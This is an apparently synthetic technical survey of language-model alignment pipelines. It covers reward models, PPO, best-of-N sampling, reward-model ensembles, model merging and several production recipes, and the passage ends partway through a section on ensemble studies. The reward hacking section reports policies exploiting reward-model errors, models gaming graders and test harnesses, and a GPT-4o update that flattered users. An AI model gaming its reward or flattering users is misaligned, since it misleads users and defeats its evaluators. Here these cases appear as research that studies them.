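# Best-of-N Sampling, Reward-Model Ensembles and Model Merging in Language-Model Alignment Pipelines

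## The stages of an alignment pipeline and the terms they use

An alignment pipeline is the sequence of training stages that turns a pretrained language model into an assistant. Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text taken largely from the web, and the resulting model continues text rather than answering requests. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and answer in ways people prefer. The classic pipeline has three stages: supervised fine-tuning on example answers, reward-model training on human preferences, and reinforcement learning against that reward model. Practitioners call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

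*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set the pattern. The OpenAI team put the language model GPT-3 through the three stages and named the result InstructGPT. Human labelers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. Many developers now also sample several answers and keep the best, combine the scores of several reward models, or average the weights of separately trained models. Each addition repairs or replaces some part of the three stages.

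### Supervised fine-tuning

A pretrained model given the prompt "Explain why the sky is blue in one sentence" may not answer it. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of a model that is asked about the capital of France and continues with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) fixes the format. Developers collect prompts with good answers and train on them with the loss they used in pretraining, the negative log-probability of each token given the tokens before it:

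$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the example answer, and $\pi$ is the model. From this stage on, the model is called the policy, meaning a distribution over answers to a prompt. The sum usually covers only the answer's tokens, so the model learns to answer the question about the sky, not to generate it.

OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts for this stage of InstructGPT. Lambert puts the number for a strong modern model at around a million and says synthetic answers now work best on most tasks. The InstructGPT SFT models began to overfit after one pass through the data by the usual test, loss on held-out examples. Ouyang and colleagues made 16 passes anyway because further training kept improving the human ratings, so token-prediction loss is evidently a poor guide to whether people like the answers.

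SFT also needs a person or a stronger model to write the ideal answer, and for qualities such as tone or harmlessness there may be no single ideal. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in a statistical survey that people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write a perfect one.

### Preference pairs and the reward model

Suppose the SFT model produces two answers to the sky prompt. In Lambert's example from *Lecture 2*, one answer names Rayleigh scattering and explains that molecules in the air scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. The other mentions light interacting with the atmosphere "and stuff" and concludes that it is basically just physics. A labeler picks the first. The prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer form a preference pair.

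OpenAI saved labelers' time by having them rank between four and nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. Pairs from the same ranking have many answers in common. When the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass over the data. Keeping each prompt's pairs together in one training batch prevented the overfitting.

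A reward model learns from such pairs to give any answer a numerical score. Developers usually start from the SFT model and swap the layer that predicts tokens for one that outputs a single number. To connect scores with choices, they assume the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. The probability that a labeler prefers answer $y_c$ to answer $y_r$ is

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_c)}}{e^{r(x,y_c)} + e^{r(x,y_r)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

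where $r$ is the score and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Training makes the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing

$$L_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

Suppose the reward model gives the Rayleigh answer 2.0 and the vague answer 0.5. The gap of 1.5 corresponds to an 82% chance that a labeler prefers the first, and the loss is 0.20. If the scores were reversed, the chance would be 18% and the loss 1.70, and the update would move the scores strongly toward the correct order.

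The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would fit the labeler's choice as well as any other pair with the same difference, so a score has no natural zero. OpenAI shifted its reward model's scores so that the labelers' own demonstrations averaged 0. The lack of a natural zero complicates combining the scores of two reward models.

Ouyang and colleagues tested how well reward models predict people's choices by splitting their labelers into five groups, training on four and testing on the fifth. The models predicted 69.6% of the choices of labelers outside their training data, against 72.4% for labelers in it. The labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so a reward model predicts a person's choices about as well as another person does. This is only partly reassuring, because these figures are averages over ordinary answers, and reinforcement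 learning searches for answers with unusually high scores.

### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

In the last classic stage, the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The objective is

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed copy, usually of the SFT model. KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. It is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over the policy's own answers, and its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. If training has made the Rayleigh answer 20 times as likely as under the reference model, that answer contributes $\log 20 \approx 3.0$ nats, and with $\beta = 0.1$ its score falls from 2.0 to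 1.7.

The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes distance relative to score. The exact solution multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to one. For the two sky answers, whose scores differ by 1.5, $\beta = 1$ multiplies the odds of the better one by 4.5, and $\beta = 0.1$ multiplies them by more than three million. A small coefficient lets the policy concentrate on the answers the reward model scores highest, while a large one keeps it close to the SFT model.

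Developers can't enumerate all possible answers, so they approximate the solution with an algorithm, classically proximal policy optimization (PPO). In OpenAI's version, the policy answers one of 31,000 prompts without human labels, the reward model scores the finished answer, and the KL penalty is subtracted at each token. Another network, the value model, estimates the expected score. The advantage, $A$, is the actual result minus the expected one. PPO makes the answer's tokens more likely when the advantage is positive and less likely when it is negative.

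PPO also limits the size of each step. Let $\rho$ be a token's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the answer. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) proposed maximizing

$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

With $\epsilon = 0.2$, an update gains nothing more from a good token once its probability has risen by 20%. Clipping limits how much the policy changes in each update, while the KL penalty limits how far it drifts from the SFT model over thousands of updates. By the end of those updates, the policy should give answers like the Rayleigh one far more often and answers like the "and stuff" one rarely. SFT cannot directly teach the policy which answers to avoid, because it only shows answers to copy.

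### Reward hacking

The reward model is a proxy for quality, and a policy optimized hard against it can exploit its errors. This is called reward hacking, or overoptimization in many papers, when the reward-model score rises through those errors while true quality stalls or falls. For example, if longer answers were always better in the preference data, the reward model may keep giving higher scores to longer accounts of Rayleigh scattering, even when the prompt asked for one sentence. In *Lecture 9*, Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model does worse on new examples of the same measure. A policy that hacks its reward does improve on the reward model's measure, even on new prompts, but the measure itself is faulty.

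*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gave the problem its standard picture. Tracking true quality throughout training would take a prohibitive number of human judgments, so the experiment used a "gold" reward model in place of humans. This model, which had 6 billion parameters and came from the InstructGPT work, labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as better. The team trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimized a policy of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, either with PPO or by sampling many answers and keeping the one the proxy scored highest, and scored the results with both the proxy and the gold model.

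The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score climbed with it at first, flattened, and then fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and $a$ and $b$ for fitted constants that differ between the two methods, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{PPO}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The first curve is a parabola that peaks at $d = a/2b$. At twice that distance, the policy is no better than it was at the start. Gao and colleagues chose this form after seeing data for up to 1,000 samples per prompt, and it still fit in a later test with up to 60,000.

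Larger proxy reward models delayed and reduced the fall in gold score. More preference data also helped, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. PPO used far more KL divergence than best-of-N for a comparable amount of optimization, so KL is a poor measure for comparing the two methods. The KL penalty did not raise the gold score at a given distance from the starting policy and had only the same effect as stopping the run early. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend heavily on their settings, and Lambert still calls the penalty the main control in practice. The experiment does not capture any gap between the answers labelers choose and what they actually want, because it treats the gold model's scores as the truth.

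Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with newer models: a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. They asked how far a policy should move for a given amount of preference data. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$ nats, the gain in gold score grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$. This form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their measurements. Because of the logarithm, going from a thousand comparisons to a million only doubles the KL budget that the data can support and raises the attainable gain by about 40%.

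Reward hacking has also affected a widely used product. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed nearly anything they said, and withdrew it three days later. According to Lambert's account of the company's postmortem, a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks had outweighed the main rewards. The update scored well on offline benchmarks, and users in trials preferred it. Some expert testers felt that something was off, but OpenAI had no held-out evaluator for flattery, meaning a judge not used in training or in selecting answers.

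### Why developers add further stages

Most additions to the classic pipeline address three weaknesses: the reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgment, online reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute and is unstable, and training for one goal damages other abilities.

To limit the effect of a reward model's errors, developers can use a reward-model ensemble, which scores each answer with several reward models and combines the scores into one. They hope the models err on different answers, so that an answer one model overrates gets low scores from the others.

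PPO is demanding to run because it needs the policy, the reference model, the reward model and a value model, and the policy must keep generating fresh text throughout. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* describes the classic process as often "complex and brittle", and OpenAI kept to reward models of 6 billion parameters partly because training at 175 billion could be unstable. Best-of-N sampling avoids reinforcement learning by drawing N answers to a prompt and keeping the one that the reward model scores highest. It changes no weights, but every reply requires generating N answers.

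Many current recipes have instead replaced PPO with something lighter:

- Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) adopts, drops the value model and judges each answer against the scores of a group of answers to the same prompt.
- Direct preference optimization (DPO), from the *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) paper, trains the policy on the preference pairs themselves with a simple classification-style loss, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning.
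- Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the learned reward model with a checker, for instance one that compares a mathematical answer with the known solution.

None of these methods eliminates reward hacking. Aouad and colleagues note that earlier researchers found the same rise and fall in quality under direct methods that use no reward model, and Lambert describes models that exploit graders and test harnesses instead of solving the task. DPO is simpler than PPO, and the DPO paper reports similar or better results, but Lambert judges that methods based on reinforcement learning "continue to win out" even though they require more infrastructure.

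The damage that alignment training does to a model's other abilities is called the alignment tax. An early example is InstructGPT, which did worse on some reading-comprehension and translation tests until OpenAI mixed pretraining text into the PPO stage. Model merging computes one set of weights from several trained models, most simply as a weighted average. Developers use it after training to recover lost abilities or to combine the skills of several specialist models in one, as Cohere did with Command A.

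## How production models order the stages

Several developers of open-weight models have published the order of their training stages. Nearly all begin with SFT. After that, they differ on whether to merge models once, repeatedly or never, and on whether to train on human preferences before or after training on problems with checkable answers. Some explain why they chose their order, but hardly any publish ablations that measure the effect of removing or changing a stage.

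### Granite 3.0

IBM's Granite 3.0 combines almost all the additions to the classic pipeline in one recipe. IBM released this family of small models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, in October 2024. In IBM's *Granite 3.0 Language Models*, the company describes four stages after pretraining:

1. SFT runs in two phases. The first uses about 20 million samples of mixed data, and the second uses 100,000 samples that concentrate on high-quality, multi-turn reasoning.
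2. In a single round of best-of-N, the model writes 64 answers to each prompt, two reward models rank them, and the model trains on the winners.
3. PPO follows, with a reward that averages the scores of three reward models.
4. A short run of BRAIn, a method from IBM's own researchers, completes the alignment. It also uses averaged reward-model scores.

At each stage, IBM trains several models that each specialize in a domain, such as reasoning or multilingual understanding, and merges their weights before starting the next stage.

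IBM describes the order inconsistently. The caption of its pipeline diagram lists BRAIn first, then PPO, then a final round of best-of-N. The main text twice gives the order as best-of-N, then PPO, then BRAIn, so the caption is probably wrong.

IBM says it uses best-of-N because training on the selected answers is "by far the simplest yet very effective" technique. Because the company collected no human judgments of its models' answers, it compensated with an ensemble of very different kinds of reward model. About 40% of the prompts for the three alignment stages were general English, 30% concerned safety, 25% code and 5% mathematics.

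Granite 3.0 was trained on far more examples in SFT than in PPO. The PPO stage made 1,000 updates with eight examples each, or 8,000 examples, compared with 20 million in the first phase of SFT. PPO also trained only LoRA adapters, which are small matrices added to the model while its original weights stay fixed. However, a small stage can still change a model's behavior noticeably.

### How BRAIn works

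BRAIn stands for Bayesian Reward-conditioned Amortized Inference. Pandey, Nandwani and colleagues (2024), in *BRAIn*, treat alignment as a problem of conditional probability: given that an answer is good, which answer is it likely to be? Bayes' rule gives

$$p(y \mid x, G=1) = \frac{p(y \mid x)\; p(G=1 \mid x, y)}{p(G=1 \mid x)}$$

Here $p(y \mid x)$ is the SFT model's probability of answer $y$, and $G=1$ means that the answer is good. The reward model supplies the probability that $G=1$ for a given answer. If the reward model follows the Bradley–Terry formula, the resulting distribution is the exact solution of the KL-penalized objective. PPO and BRAIn therefore have the same target distribution but use different methods to approach it.

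A developer could sample from this target directly by drawing answers from the SFT model and rejecting them until a good one appeared, but that would be expensive for every reply. BRAIn trains the policy to imitate the target instead. For each prompt it draws $n$ answers from a recent copy of the policy, called the proposal. It then computes two shares for each answer. The share $\hat\alpha_i$ is how much of the probability answer $i$ should have among the $n$ answers according to the target, and $\hat\beta_i$ is how much it has under the current policy. Both shares correct for how likely the proposal was to draw the answer in the first place. The policy $\pi$ then moves in the direction

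$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(\hat\alpha_i - \hat\beta_i\big)\, \nabla \log \pi(y_i \mid x)$$

Suppose that $\beta = 1$ and that, of the two answers about the blue sky, the Rayleigh answer scores 2.0 and the vague one 0.5. The policy and the proposal are both the SFT model at the start of training, so each answer has a current share of 0.50. The target shares are 0.82 for the Rayleigh answer and 0.18 for the vague one, which gives them weights of +0.32 and −0.32. Once the policy has raised the odds of the Rayleigh answer 4.5-fold, the current shares match the target shares and the update stops.

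If $\hat\beta_i$ were not subtracted, every sampled answer would have a positive weight, and training would raise the probability of bad answers along with good ones. Earlier methods of this type had struggled because their updates were noisy, and Pandey and colleagues found that subtracting the policy's share greatly improved performance. They report that BRAIn significantly outperformed DPO at summarizing text and on a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. They also prove that one version of DPO, in which the SFT model writes the answers and a reward model scores them, is a special case of BRAIn.

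KL divergence between the policy and the target is not symmetric, and PPO and BRAIn minimize it in opposite directions. PPO minimizes the divergence averaged over the policy's own answers, which strongly penalizes answers that the target makes improbable but puts little weight on good answers that the policy no longer gives. BRAIn minimizes a version averaged over the target's answers, which penalizes leaving good answers out. IBM used both in sequence and replaced BRAIn's proposal with the updated policy every 100 steps.

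### What the stages added to Granite 3.0

IBM found that SFT, PPO and BRAIn were all important for scores on automatic evaluations, including those of chat ability. It also found that the full sequence of best-of-N, PPO and BRAIn outperformed each method alone. IBM gives no figures for either finding, and it reports no scores for the SFT model before alignment, for a model trained without BRAIn, or for the separate models before a merge.

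IBM publishes scores for the pretrained model and the finished one. The 8-billion-parameter version went from solving 52% of the programming problems in the HumanEval test to solving 65%. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, hardly changed, going from 65.5 to 65.8. Its score on SQuAD 2.0, a test of reading comprehension, fell from 32.9 to 21.6. That fall looks like an alignment tax, but the scores cover all of post-training, so any stage could have caused it.

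A further weakness is that IBM validated its merged models on the same internal benchmarks it had used to choose training data and settings. Because these benchmarks were not held out, a merge that scores well on them may be partly fitted to them.

### The simpler recipe of Granite 4.1

By 2026 IBM had moved to a simpler set of methods. *Granite 4.1 LLMs* describes post-training as SFT on about 4.1 million samples, followed by four stages of reinforcement learning that all use a version of GRPO. The pipeline no longer includes PPO, BRAIn, best-of-N training or the reward-model ensemble. IBM merges models only at the end of pretraining, after each extension of the context length.

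Like best-of-N, GRPO compares several answers to each prompt, here 16. But it also learns from the worse answers, which best-of-N training discards.

The four stages run in this order:

1. *Multi-domain reinforcement learning* covers mathematics, science, logic, instruction following, database queries, general chat and other tasks together, using about 45,500 prompts.
2. *RLHF* trains on about 17,900 chat prompts, with a reward model that handles several languages.
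3. *Identity and knowledge calibration* lasts only about 40 training steps. It mainly improves how the model identifies itself.
4. *Mathematics reinforcement learning* uses about 13,500 prompts.

IBM says it tried various recipes and found that this sequence best limited catastrophic forgetting (the loss of earlier abilities during new training) while raising scores across domains. Because the first stage mixes all domains, each update reflects every task and no single task can dominate. In the RLHF stage, IBM raised the KL coefficient from 0.05 to 0.09 and lowered the learning rate to keep the policy from drifting. Mathematics scores still fell, and the last stage is partly meant to restore them.

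After the RLHF stage, the average score on AlpacaEval, a test of chat quality, was 18.9 points above that of the SFT models. After the mathematics stage, scores were above the SFT models' by 3.8 points on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and by 23.5 points on a harder set from DeepMind. All three gains are measured from the SFT models, so they include any contribution from earlier reinforcement-learning stages. IBM does not say how much RLHF lowered mathematics scores, or whether the final mathematics stage reduced the gain in chat quality.

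IBM does not explain why it gave up the methods of Granite 3.0, so the change is not evidence that they failed. Granite 4.2 is closer to 4.1 than to 3.0. IBM's *Granite 4.2 brings native reasoning to enterprise agents* describes SFT followed by "foundational" reinforcement learning on mathematics, science, coding, reasoning and tool use. This foundational phase combines checkers with reward models. The two larger models then go through another phase on agent tasks such as software engineering and search. The recipe also includes RLHF, but IBM does not say exactly where.

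### Where developers select answers

Meta used best-of-N for training in both Llama 2 (2023) and Llama 3 (2024), and many later developers followed its approach. For Llama 2, Meta followed SFT with several rounds of rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which is further SFT on the answers that a reward model scored highest among several samples. It added PPO only in the last round. Meta used separate reward models for helpfulness and safety.

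For Llama 3, Meta repeated the same cycle six times. In each round, it trained a reward model on new preference data, ran SFT with answers the reward model had selected, and then ran DPO. At each of these steps, it also averaged the weights of models from different training runs. Meta dropped PPO in favor of DPO because it found that DPO took less compute with very large models and led to better instruction following.

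Cohere, a Canadian developer of models for businesses, moved answer selection close to the end. Cohere's *Command A* (2025) describes a model of 111 billion parameters that alternates between one shared model and six specialists:

1. Cohere trains one model to follow instructions.
2. It makes six copies and trains each by SFT as a specialist in code, safety, mathematics, multilingual tasks, answering from retrieved documents, or general and long-context work.
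3. It merges the six specialists into one model.
4. From the merged model it trains six new specialists, this time with reinforcement learning or preference training.
5. It merges these as well.
6. It "polishes" the result with best-of-N training, followed by alternating rounds of offline preference training and online reinforcement learning.

Offline training uses a fixed set of answers, while online training has the current policy write new ones. In the polishing phase, Cohere has the model write four answers to each prompt and trains it on the one its reward model ranks highest. For Granite 3.0, IBM generated 64 answers per prompt, 16 times as many, so each winning answer was chosen from a much larger set.

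Cohere explains its order more fully than most developers do. It splits the model into specialists so that teams can work at the same time, and because domains need different kinds of reward. Code and mathematics have checkable answers, while safety and multilingual quality rely on preference pairs. Cohere merges before reinforcement learning because it found, at least for code, that training from a merged model was more stable and gave better results than training from an individual one. Polishing comes last because a merged model may have flaws that none of the specialists had, and because good specialists do not guarantee a combined model that people like. Cohere alternates offline and online training to avoid losing abilities and to reduce reward hacking.

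Llama 2, Llama 3, Granite 3.0 and Command A were each trained on selected answers shortly before being optimized against preferences or a reward model. A likely reason is that selection takes little compute, is stable, and gives the next stage a better starting point. Granite 3.0 fits this pattern only if IBM's main text is correct, because the caption puts best-of-N after PPO.

Google DeepMind built selection and merging into Gemma 3's reinforcement learning. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes distillation, in which a small model learns to match a larger teacher's predictions, and a reinforcement-learning phase based on three methods. BOND trains a policy to produce answers like those best-of-N would select, WARM averages the weights of several reward models, and WARP averages the weights of several policies. The reward also includes the results of running code and the known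 solutions to mathematics problems. Google DeepMind does not specify whether distillation comes before reinforcement learning or overlaps with it.

On the MATH benchmark, the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 scored 89.0, against 55.6 for Gemma 2 at the same size, and even the 4-billion-parameter version scored 75.6. Google DeepMind credits its post-training recipe with significant gains in mathematics, chat and other areas. But Gemma 3 also had a different pretraining mixture and architecture, and the published ablations of its design do not test BOND, WARM or WARP.

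### Human preferences before or after checkable problems

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) trains its models in three stages. In *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), these are SFT, then DPO on preference data, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards on problems that a checker can grade. For the 32-billion-parameter version, Ai2 replaced PPO with GRPO in the last stage, which also removed the need for a reward model there.

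*Olmo 3* (2025) keeps the sequence of SFT, preference tuning and reinforcement learning for both its Think model, which writes out its reasoning before answering, and its Instruct model, which answers directly. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) describes how the two are connected in the 7-billion-parameter family. The Think model first learns from about 2.3 million reasoning traces written by two other models, then from about 200,000 preference pairs. The Instruct model starts from the Think model after SFT, rather than the base model. It has its own SFT stage with about 2.2 million examples, which removes the reasoning traces, followed by DPO with about 260,000 pairs and then reinforcement learning.

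Ai2 also trained several versions of Olmo 3 with reinforcement learning directly on the base model, skipping SFT and DPO. Each version learns from one type of task, such as mathematics or code. Ai2 has released the models at each stage, so outside researchers can compare this approach with the standard order. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the order, because the versions also use different training data.

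Human-preference training comes last for Command A and in the middle for the OLMo models. Granite 4.1 has four reinforcement-learning stages, with RLHF second and mathematics last. Cohere wanted the final stage to set the tone and style of answers on every subject. IBM found that RLHF reduced mathematical performance, so it put the mathematics stage later to recover the loss. Both reasons are reasonable, but they favor opposite orders. IBM publishes scores only for the order it kept, and Cohere supports its choice with reasoning and general observations, so neither has shown how the same model would perform with the two stages swapped.

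### The recipes compared

The table covers the stages after pretraining.

| Model | Order of stages | Source of reward | Best-of-N in training | Merging | Published evidence on stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (2023) | SFT → rounds of rejection-sampling fine-tuning → PPO | Two reward models | Yes, before PPO | None reported | Win rates for successive versions |
| Llama 3 (2024) | Six rounds of reward modeling → SFT → DPO | Reward model and preference pairs | Yes, to select SFT answers | At each step | No ablation of the order |
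| Granite 3.0 (2024) | SFT → best-of-N → PPO → BRAIn | Ensemble of two or three reward models | Yes, 64 answers | Before each new stage | Statements without figures |
| OLMo 2 (2025) | SFT → DPO → reinforcement learning | Preference pairs, then checkers | Not a separate stage | Not a separate stage | Scores after each stage |
| Gemma 3 (2025) | Distillation and reinforcement learning, exact order not stated | Averaged reward models and checkers | Through BOND | Through WARM and WARP | No ablation of post-training methods |
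| Command A (2025) | SFT → specialists → merge → specialists → merge → polishing | Reward model, preference pairs and checkers | Yes, 4 answers, in polishing | Twice, plus merges within some specialists' training | Specialists compared with the final model |
| Olmo 3 (2025) | SFT → DPO → reinforcement learning | Preference pairs, then rewards that vary by task | Not a separate stage | Not a separate stage | Models released after each stage |
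| Granite 4.1 (2026) | SFT → four stages of reinforcement learning | Reward model for chat, other rewards by domain | No | Only in pretraining | Gains over the SFT models |
| Gemma 4 (2026) | "Similar" to Gemma 3 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | None |

OLMo 2's scores after each stage are the most useful evidence in the last column, though they are not a full ablation. They show how much DPO adds after SFT and how much reinforcement learning adds after DPO, but not whether reinforcement learning would have reached the same result without DPO. Testing this would require training the model again without DPO, which is expensive at production scale.

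### What developers leave undisclosed

Developers may disclose less about a new version of a model than about the previous one. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes post-training as similar to Gemma 3's, with the significant addition of a thinking mode that lets the model reason before it answers. The report does not name BOND, WARM or WARP, so it is unclear whether Gemma 4 uses any of them. The 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 scored 89.2 on the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 20.8 for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. The thinking mode probably accounts for much of the difference, but no figures separate its effect from those of better pretraining and other changes.

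The largest closed laboratories disclose less about their flagship models. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI named RLHF but withheld the details of the training method, citing competition and safety. By contrast, its InstructGPT paper gave the number of prompts in each stage. Google DeepMind says it designed Gemma 3 together with its closed Gemini models, but that does not mean Gemini has the same post-training recipe.

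Google DeepMind reproduces part of a June 2026 ranking from Arena, a site where people compare anonymous models' answers. Anthropic's closed model Claude Fable 5 was first, and the highest open-weight model was fifteenth. Gemma 4 was forty-third and Gemma 3 was 157th. Most of the detailed evidence about best-of-N, ensembles and merging therefore comes from models well below the top of that ranking. The published recipes may not generalize to the leading models, whose developers may order the stages quite differently.

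## Scoring answers with several reward models

Reward-model ensembles come in several designs, including the one IBM used for Granite 3.0. How well an ensemble guards against reward hacking depends on how its developers make the members differ and how they combine the scores.

### Building an ensemble

Training a reward model five times in exactly the same way would give five copies, so something in the training has to vary. The main options are:

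- *Fine-tuning seeds.* A random seed sets the starting weights of the new scoring layer and the order of the training examples. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five models on identical data with different seeds.
- *Data splits.* Each member trains on a different sample of the preference pairs. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes five small GPT-2 models, each trained on a shuffled 90% of a public dialogue dataset from Anthropic.
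- *Adapters or heads.* The members share one large network, and each adds only a LoRA adapter or a final scoring layer of its own. This is the cheapest option.
- *Pretraining seeds.* Each member starts from a language model that the developer pretrained separately. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, built ensembles this way at Google, and it is by far the most expensive option.

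A developer can also combine reward models of quite different kinds, as IBM did.

Data splits may create less variety among reward models than they seem to. Any two 90% samples share at least 80% of the full dataset. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* converted its five models' scores into probabilities that an answer was the preferred one, and the standard deviation of those probabilities across the models averaged only 0.04. Yet the ensemble scored the human-rejected answer higher on 34% of the test pairs. Some of those human choices were surely noise, but the five models probably made most of their mistakes together. Splitting also leaves each model with less data, which is why Coste and colleagues trained every model on the full dataset.

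### Combining the scores

Suppose five reward models score two answers to the same prompt. Answer A gets 2.0, 1.8, 2.1, 1.9 and −1.0. Answer B gets 1.2, 1.1, 1.3, 1.2 and 1.2. The common rules disagree about which is better:

| Rule | Answer A | Answer B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.36 | 1.20 | A |
| Median | 1.90 | 1.20 | A |
| Minimum | −1.00 | 1.10 | B |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 0.18 | 1.14 | B |

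The last two rules are pessimistic, because they lower an answer's score when the models disagree about it. This is right if four models overrate A, perhaps for its length, and the fifth does not, but wrong if A is good and the fifth model misjudges it. The scores alone are not enough to tell which is the case.

Coste and colleagues use a pessimistic rule with an adjustable strength, which subtracts the variance of the scores multiplied by a coefficient $\lambda$:

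$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i r_i - \lambda\,\text{Var}(r_1,\dots,r_n)$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, A falls to 0.66 and B stays at 1.20, so B wins. With $\lambda = 0.1$, A scores 1.22 and narrowly wins.

Suppose all five models give a third answer, C, a score of 2.0 even though it is bad. Its mean, median and minimum are all 2.0, and its standard deviation is zero, so it beats both A and B under every rule. An ensemble can't protect against a mistake that all its members make.

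### Why the scores need a common zero

Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero, so each reward model's scores for a prompt can all include an arbitrary constant, and that constant can differ between prompts.

Suppose the fifth model adds 3 to both of its scores, giving A 2.0 and B 4.2. It still puts B 2.2 points ahead, so it fits the preference data exactly as well as before. But the minimum is now 1.8 for A and 1.1 for B, and the mean minus the standard deviation is 1.86 for A and 0.60 for B. Both pessimistic rules now choose A instead of B, although no model has changed its ranking. The plain mean still puts A ahead by 0.16, because the constant raises both means equally.

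Eisenstein and colleagues fix the zero during training. They add a small penalty to the reward model's loss,

$$\eta\,\big(r(x,y_c) + r(x,y_r)\big)^2$$

with $\eta = 0.01$ for preference data. The penalty pulls the two scores in each pair toward a sum of zero. If a model gives the chosen answer 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5, the penalty favors 0.75 and −0.75, which have the same difference. Reward models trained on ratings of single answers, such as labels for factual consistency, already have a fixed zero and need no such correction.

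Members can also differ in scale, and then the model with the widest spread of scores dominates the mean. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, subtract a constant from each model's scores and divide the result by another, setting both constants on separate calibration data. They warn that a single adjustment per model does not remove offsets that vary by prompt.

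### Tests against a synthetic gold model

Coste and colleagues ran the first study of ensembles as a defense against overoptimization in language models. They used Gao and colleagues' design, in which a large gold reward model stands in for human judgment. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy had 1.4 billion, and the proxy reward models had between 7 million and 1.3 billion. The gold model labeled pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts. In some runs, the team then flipped 25% of the labels to imitate the rate at which human labelers disagree.

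They optimized against ensembles of five and against each member alone. For best-of-N they drew up to 12,500 answers per prompt, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats. With reward models of 44 million parameters, ensembles raised the final gold score over the average single model by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with flipped labels. These percentages depend on where zero falls on the gold model's scale, so the shape of the curves is better evidence than the size of the gains. The gold score never turned downward under the minimum or the variance penalty, but it did under the mean when the labels were noisy.

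Overoptimization was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the two pessimistic rules reduced it but did not stop it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 stopped it without noticeably lowering the gold score. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which constrained the policy enough to lower its final score.

During PPO with noisy labels, the variance among the five models' scores grew about 2.5-fold when the policy maximized their mean, but only about 20% under the variance penalty. This difference suggests why pessimism helped. A policy trained on the mean can drift toward answers that one or two models wildly overrate, and the penalty lowers the reward for those answers.

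Most reasonable values of $\lambda$ worked. Going from three ensemble members to four helped noticeably, while a fifth added little. The gains from the ensemble came on top of those from larger reward models and more preference data. The pessimistic rules beat a single reward model even when the reward models were about as large as the policy.

### Tests with human preferences

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less favorable conclusion using human preference data. They pretrained the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times, which gave 25 reward models per size and task, so they could compare ensembles whose members had different pretraining with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning.

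The three tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, continuing a helpful dialogue, and writing news summaries consistent with their source. On ordinary test pairs, the 25 models were about equally accurate. At the largest size, their accuracy on the Reddit task averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

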